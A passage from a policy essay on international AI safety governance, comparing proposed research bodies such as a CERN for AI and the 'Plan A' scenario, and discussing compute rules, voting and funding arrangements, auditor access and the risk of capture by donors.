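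The hardest objection is that the rule doesn't cover some rivals. The AI Futures Project replies that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and would have less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow the leaders closely, but less so as they catch up. Gan's one-year limit on delays is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a rival would need about a year to catch up. The delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their plan would use up that whole lead if the rival kept going at full speed. Frontier companies also use only part of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out, so a rule for them alone would leave many chips uncovered.

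There are also legal obstacles. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no US statute mentions how companies divide their compute, and that a company which lets auditors in voluntarily can shut them out when the findings become inconvenient. Banks cannot shut examiners out, because the law gives examiners a right of access. Anonymous comments are weak evidence about the law, but recent agreements do leave out compute requirements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but does not require companies to spend any compute on safety research, as Gan notes.

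### What would an international body add?

National governments would have to pass and enforce these rules, since only they can punish a company. The AI Futures Project thinks it may be easier to start with the United States alone and extend the rules to other countries later. An international body would be most useful for making one country's rules credible to another.

An international body could first set a common standard. If one government counts chips and another counts computing power, or if they define capabilities research differently, two companies that both report using 20% of their compute for safety may be using very different shares. The body could publish common definitions and rates for converting chips to computing power, and train auditors to apply them consistently.

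It could also send auditors from several countries into each company. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American auditor's report on an American company, and vice versa. Even good audits would leave some doubt. If an error of 6% means six percentage points, a company that reports using 20% of its compute for capabilities research might really be using 26%. In Gan's model, this would speed up its research by about 14%. A country with a long lead could tolerate that, but one that was only slightly ahead might find it hard to accept.

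Countries would need a reason to let the auditors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests selling the advanced chips needed to train and run frontier models only to countries that join. This could work well for countries that depend on imported chips, but it gives less leverage over a country that makes its own and none over the country that controls the supply. That country would need other reasons to join, and the wider US–China agreement that the AI Futures Project calls Plan A is meant to provide some.

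An international body could use the published research even if it had no inspectors. If several companies each had to publish a quarter of their work, they would produce far more than any government could follow, and some would probably study the same easily measured problems. The body's staff could read it all, repeat the most important experiments and list the problems that no company was working on. A fund the size of the Alignment Project could then concentrate on those problems.

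## What international research body has been proposed, and who would control it?

Researchers have proposed several international bodies for AI research, but most would build advanced AI or change how companies build it. Only the AI Safety Project, which Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023, would exist mainly to do safety research, and their proposal specifies neither a budget nor a voting rule. Rules that CERN and other organizations already use could do a lot to protect such a body from its donors' influence. Guaranteed access to AI companies' best models would be much harder to arrange.

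### Four designs

Ho and colleagues modelled their proposed AI Safety Project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an international nuclear fusion experiment. The project would recruit leading researchers and give them engineers, a lot of compute, and access to advanced models through agreements with AI companies. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to start it together with frontier companies and charities, and wanted more countries to join later. The project would publish its safety findings. Member states could own commercially valuable inventions jointly or get cheap licences to them, which would give countries a reason to join.

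The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a much more detailed plan. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes an institution that would study how to make AI reliable, but would also train cutting-edge models, build applications and work on chips. The estimated cost is €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, roughly a thousand times the Alignment Project's first round, with about €25 billion going to data centres. The first members would be countries in the European Union (EU) and the wider European Economic Area (EEA), plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

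A board with one political representative from each country would control this institution. Companies could advise it but not vote. Two boards of independent experts would advise on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and whether its models were safe to release. Programme directors would run the research for five to seven years at a time with a lot of freedom, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency.

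The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries that have good AI researchers but too little compute to build frontier models alone. These "bridge powers" would pool money, compute, data and staff to build their own models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that they will otherwise depend on American or Chinese AI, or fall behind. Responsible development is one of the partnership's goals, but its main purpose is to protect its members' independence.

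Those members would start far behind the United States in AI compute. According to the blueprint, the other G7 countries had about 7% as much in October 2025. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who moved to American companies long ago, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

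The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and delay it until 2040. This policy, called Plan A, leaves research with companies rather than creating a central laboratory. The companies train models in data centres that both governments can inspect, and nearly all their research becomes public. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, anyone could buy compute in the research data centres and study the newest models with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

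| | AI Safety Project | CERN for AI | Oxford partnership | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments worried about AI risk, companies and charities | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Middle powers with AI expertise | The United States and China, with others joining later |
| Money | No figure | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly from governments and the EU | Members' contributions, no total | Companies pay for their own research |
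| Compute | Its own | Its own | Members' pooled data centres | Companies' data centres, open to paying outsiders |
| Frontier models | Access by agreement with companies | Builds its own | Builds its own | Anyone can pay to study them |
| Decisions | No rule | Board of governments, with votes partly weighted by investment | No rule | Bargaining between governments |

A body that builds its own models doesn't need companies' permission to study them, but it has to keep up with the companies. Petropoulos and colleagues' budget comes to at most €12 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's operating costs for a single quarter. With that budget, the institution would probably study models well behind the frontier. If it did catch up, it would add another competitor to the AI race.

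LawAI, a legal think tank, describes a joint laboratory for the United States and China instead. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the compute for running them roughly equally. Neither country would then have a reason to race the other, but both would have to trust a shared model with their most important work.

### How CERN shares costs and votes

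Under CERN's founding convention, member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the Council, which sets the programme and budget. Germany pays about a fifth of the total and has one vote, the same as Bulgaria. The Council can also cap the percentage any one member has to pay. Petropoulos and colleagues note that countries commit to funding CERN for at least seven years, which is long enough to plan and build large equipment.

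Under the proposal, countries that invest more in the AI institution would get more votes, whereas CERN gives each member country one vote. Suppose ten countries fund a body, one pays half the cost, and the other nine split the rest equally. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes.

| Voting rule | Largest payer's share of votes | Allies it needs to block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per country | 10% | 3 |
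| Half the votes shared equally, half by contribution | 30% | 1 |
| All votes by contribution | 50% | 0 |

The mixed rule rewards the largest payer without letting it veto decisions alone. CERN's rule protects small members better, but countries may accept it more easily in particle physics, where being outvoted rarely makes a country less powerful. A government that paid half the cost of a frontier AI model might not accept a tenth of the votes.

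Abecassis and colleagues suggest a different use of CERN's example, in which members could contribute in proportion to their means and get access to the models based on what they gave. That rule is fair for a commercial product but would be a poor one for safety methods, which protect more people when every developer can use them.

### Would safety researchers leave the companies?

A well-funded international laboratory might hire away the people who now make companies' models safer. Ho and colleagues take this concern seriously because safety researchers may learn most by working close to the systems, and because companies need staff who understand the dangers. They suggest that company researchers could hold joint appointments or advise the project part-time.

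Joint appointments would keep experts in the companies, but the project would then include researchers whose salaries and shares depend on the companies they study. Such a researcher might sincerely believe a rival's models are more dangerous than their own employer's. A fund that gives grants to researchers where they already work would avoid most of this problem, though those in academia would have less contact with the newest models.

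### Could outsiders study the best models?

Companies have good reasons to refuse access. Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could copy the model. Even someone who can only ask it questions may be able to train an imitation on the answers.

Ho and colleagues reply that different research needs different access. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities, or try to defeat its safeguards, through the same interface that customers use. Those who study a model's inner workings need its weights, but might learn enough from an older model that is less commercially sensitive. This is a good answer for developing methods, but a weaker one for finding faults that appear only in the newest models, which may be the most dangerous.

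The project could also restrict its membership and limit what each researcher sees. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a similar system of full and partial membership, in which only full members can work on sensitive models. Companies would probably trust a smaller group more. But if China were outside the group, Chinese companies would have little reason to open their models to it or believe its findings.

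Plan A would give everyone access while keeping the weights secret. Researchers could run experiments inside the secure data centres, but the results would leave through a connection that carries about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need almost four months to remove a ten-terabyte model. The thief could remove a small model in days, so the plan also relies on people checking the public record of everything that goes out.

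### Would publishing the research help the wrong people?

Public research is harder to contain than weights, because people can remember an idea. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives rough guesses of how many new algorithms would leak to secret projects under three sets of rules:

- Companies publish almost everything: about 67%.
- Researchers work inside a secure area but can go home, and auditors publish edited reports: about 47%.
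- Researchers stay inside sealed data centres and cannot send information out: about 14%.

The plan recommends publication, although the people who wrote it say they are not security experts. They worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only company employees can see the evidence, governments will have to rely on advisers with a strong conflict of interest. Publication would also let outside researchers find mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe. The plan would deal with leaks mainly by limiting how many new algorithms anyone develops.

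In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objected that limits on large data centres might not be enough. If researchers can still communicate freely, they might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous AI system no longer needs a large data centre. Inspectors who monitor only large data centres would then miss it. Publishing research makes this more likely, so publication is safest when governments have also slowed capabilities research, as they would under Plan A. A body that funds only safety research has an easier choice, since it can publish most of its methods and withhold details that would help an attacker.

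Plan A predicts that publication would make companies race less, because rivals could immediately copy every new algorithm. But rivals could also copy new safety methods, so companies would have less reason to invest in those too. An outside fund could pay for some of that safety work. Under Plan A, the fund's researchers could also buy access to the newest models, which often isn't for sale today.

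### Would a research body distract from binding limits?

Governments might set up a research body to show they are doing something about AI, and then avoid harder decisions. Something like this happened when they rejected a binding convention on health research and agreed to a few small projects instead.

The danger is greatest for bodies that would build frontier models. A CERN for AI or an Oxford partnership that kept up with the frontier would have to break the limits Scher and colleagues propose or get an exemption. Its members would also have billions of euros at stake when they voted on stricter rules.

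Binding limits depend on research into how to check compliance. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take another one or two years to be ready. An international body could fund that work now, so that governments could enforce limits sooner if they later agreed on them. Even without an agreement, the tools might help auditors inside a single country.

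### Who has promised to pay?

In July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies called for an international effort of roughly this kind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

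The statement includes no funding pledges, although several signatories have a large say in their companies' spending. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved. A company could act on that suggestion without waiting for a treaty by paying into a joint fund for verification research.

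Two months later, six companies signed the White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Each company will have to pay for its own safety work, but none of that money will fund joint research.

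After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an official dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019 and published reports on AI terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS, the university's security research centre. A shared vocabulary would help the two countries write joint rules, but neither set of talks has produced a research fund.

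China has called the American campaign for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Its suspicion is understandable, since the US government would be asking a country that is behind to help set the pace of AI development. Plan A predicts that China will accept an enforced tie because it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, doubts that China sees itself as losing, given that it leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. A Plan A co-author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

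The United States would also have a lot to lose. *Total research transparency would be nice* points out that making all research public would expose companies' secrets and erase much of the American lead over China. A fund that pays for verification tools would require far less of either country, so it could start while they still disagree on everything else.

Britain will have a chance to propose such a fund when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20's members include the United States, China, the EU and most of the likely members of an Oxford partnership. The presidency gives Britain a say over the agenda, but the G20 decides by consensus and has no research budget, so Britain would still need to persuade individual governments to contribute.

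The most likely first members are the governments that already fund alignment research together, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, joined by other European countries and some charities. Companies may well add money and credits. The United States and China could take part in research on verification without joining a shared laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that a project also benefit countries outside it, so that they have less reason to steal its models or cut corners on safety to compete. A safety fund can benefit these countries at little cost by publishing its results.

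### Companies that supply money and models

If an AI company left an international body, the body could replace the company's funding but not the access to its models. When a donor that gives 10% of the budget leaves, the other donors can make up the loss or the body can shrink a little. If one of three frontier companies withdraws access, researchers can no longer study that company's newest models. Vaccine companies changed CEPI's access rules because they could refuse to sign its contracts, even though there were many more vaccine makers than there are frontier AI companies.

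Companies can also influence an agenda before any body exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This means that a company helped define the problem that governments were asked to solve. That influence isn't capture, since many signatories work for OpenAI's rivals and support a slowdown that could cost OpenAI money.

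Petropoulos and colleagues try to limit companies' power by keeping them off the main board. But they would also let companies pay for programmes that suit their interests, in return for part of the rights to the results. CGIAR's donors took control of its spending in a similar way. If company-funded programmes grew faster than the common budget, companies could choose much of the research even if governments held every vote.

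### States that seek an advantage

Governments may favour research that helps their own industries. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that national representatives appoint the director and set strategy but stay out of everyday decisions about programmes, an arrangement similar to the European Space Agency's. This should reduce small favours to national industries, though a director who needs the representatives' support may still favour projects that the largest funder would like.

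The Oxford partnership is partly meant to give its members a national advantage. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits. A government that steered the partnership toward defence would therefore be serving one of the partnership's own goals rather than capturing it, but this might still leave little money for safety.

Plan A would give most of the power to two governments. *Introducing Plan A* describes the other countries as observers who hardly vote, but who receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The scenario includes an example of how the two main powers might settle a dispute:

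1. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AI models go on learning after their release.
2. Because research is public, experts everywhere notice. Many worry that a model which keeps learning could become dangerous after it has passed its safety tests.
3. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. American regulators want to ban it.
4. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban, provided that the United States adopts one too.

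*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a decision procedure. International agreements usually set rules so that disputes don't depend entirely on who is stronger. Without such rules, governments may refuse to sign, especially since Plan A would let each country destroy the other's AI compute. A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better system, but thought that public research with loose bargaining was still an improvement on the present.

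That may be true of the bargaining itself, because both governments would at least know what they were arguing about, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies would be less likely to become authoritarian than a single country, because each member would fear the others and demand checks on their power. But those checks mainly protect members from one another. A commenter on the critique pointed out that the governments carrying out any plan could agree to drop the parts that protect outsiders, and would often benefit from doing so.

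### Researchers who favour their own methods

Researchers could gain control of a safety body without taking money from anyone. Petropoulos and colleagues would let members of the board that guards the institution's mission propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. This would keep experience on the board, but CGIAR's centres, whose boards chose their own successors, proved hard to reform. The board would also advise on which programmes to start. If its first members all favoured one approach to alignment, their successors might favour it for decades.

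The field is also small, so a new body would find it hard to recruit reviewers who know the subject well and have no connection to the people they are judging. Yoshua Bengio, for example, advises the Alignment Project and co-wrote both Ho and colleagues' proposal and the Oxford blueprint. This doesn't show that he has favoured particular methods unfairly, and a new body would want advisers with that much experience.

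### Testing a design

Suppose a group of governments, charities and companies set up a fund for alignment and verification research, with the rules in the table.

| Rule | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Contributions are unrestricted and last at least five years | CGIAR's early funding was mostly unrestricted, and CERN's members commit for seven years |
| No donor supplies more than 20% of a year's spending | CERN's Council can cap a member's share, and the United Nations caps one at 22% of its regular budget |
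| Frontier companies together supply no more than 20% | No close precedent |
| Outside reviewers serve fixed terms and do not choose their successors | CGIAR and TDR both used outside experts, though under different rules |
| Nobody helps to decide on a project in which they have a stake, including company shares | The Gates Foundation has a narrower rule |
| Companies guarantee access to their newest models and cannot veto publication | Bank examiners have a legal right of access, but no international research body has one for AI models |

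The cap on each donor would lose the fund some money. If the other donors give $80 million a year, a donor can add at most $20 million. A charity that offers $60 million at once would exceed the cap, but the fund could accept the whole gift and spend it over three years, which would also give it a reserve in case another donor left. Spending the gift gradually would delay some research, which matters if early safety research does the most good, as it does in Gan's model.

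The fund would cap members' contributions to stop large members from gaining too much power. CERN and the United Nations have similar caps, but use them to stop large members from paying too much. Rich countries are usually glad to pay less, but they may resent being told they can't contribute more.

Suppose a frontier company dislikes a study of its newest model and threatens to leave. Losing access to the model would be a bigger problem than losing the company's money, because the fund would lose no more than a fifth of its budget even if every frontier company left. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the study will cost it $1 billion in sales, refusing access saves it $100 million on average, so a $20 million contract penalty will not stop it. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million, and few companies would voluntarily sign such a contract.

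A state could cause trouble in a similar way. Under these rules, the United States could not earmark its contribution or supply more than a fifth of the budget. But it could tell American companies not to share their models with foreign researchers, even if it had never joined the fund. A government might also hope to learn about weaknesses in a rival's models before anyone had fixed them. The fund could reduce that risk by giving its findings first to the developer and then to all its members at the same time.

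The rules do least to stop researchers from favouring their own methods. Unrestricted money makes this problem worse because it moves power from donors to the people who choose the projects. Fixed terms bring in new reviewers, but they may have trained with the old ones. The fund could set aside part of its budget for proposals on which reviewers strongly disagree, and choose some of the rest by lottery. It could also ask mathematicians, economists and security experts from outside the field to review the whole programme every few years. CGIAR's outside reviews reassured donors but almost never led to a centre closing, so the fund would need to decide in advance what would make it stop supporting a method.

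Most of these rules could go into the fund's founding agreement, but guaranteeing access would also require national laws. The United States could require its frontier companies to admit accredited researchers, and other countries could do the same. The fund could start without such laws by testing models through the ordinary customer interface, studying older models and developing verification tools. But research that needs the newest models' weights would then depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company could withdraw access if a study was about to embarrass it.
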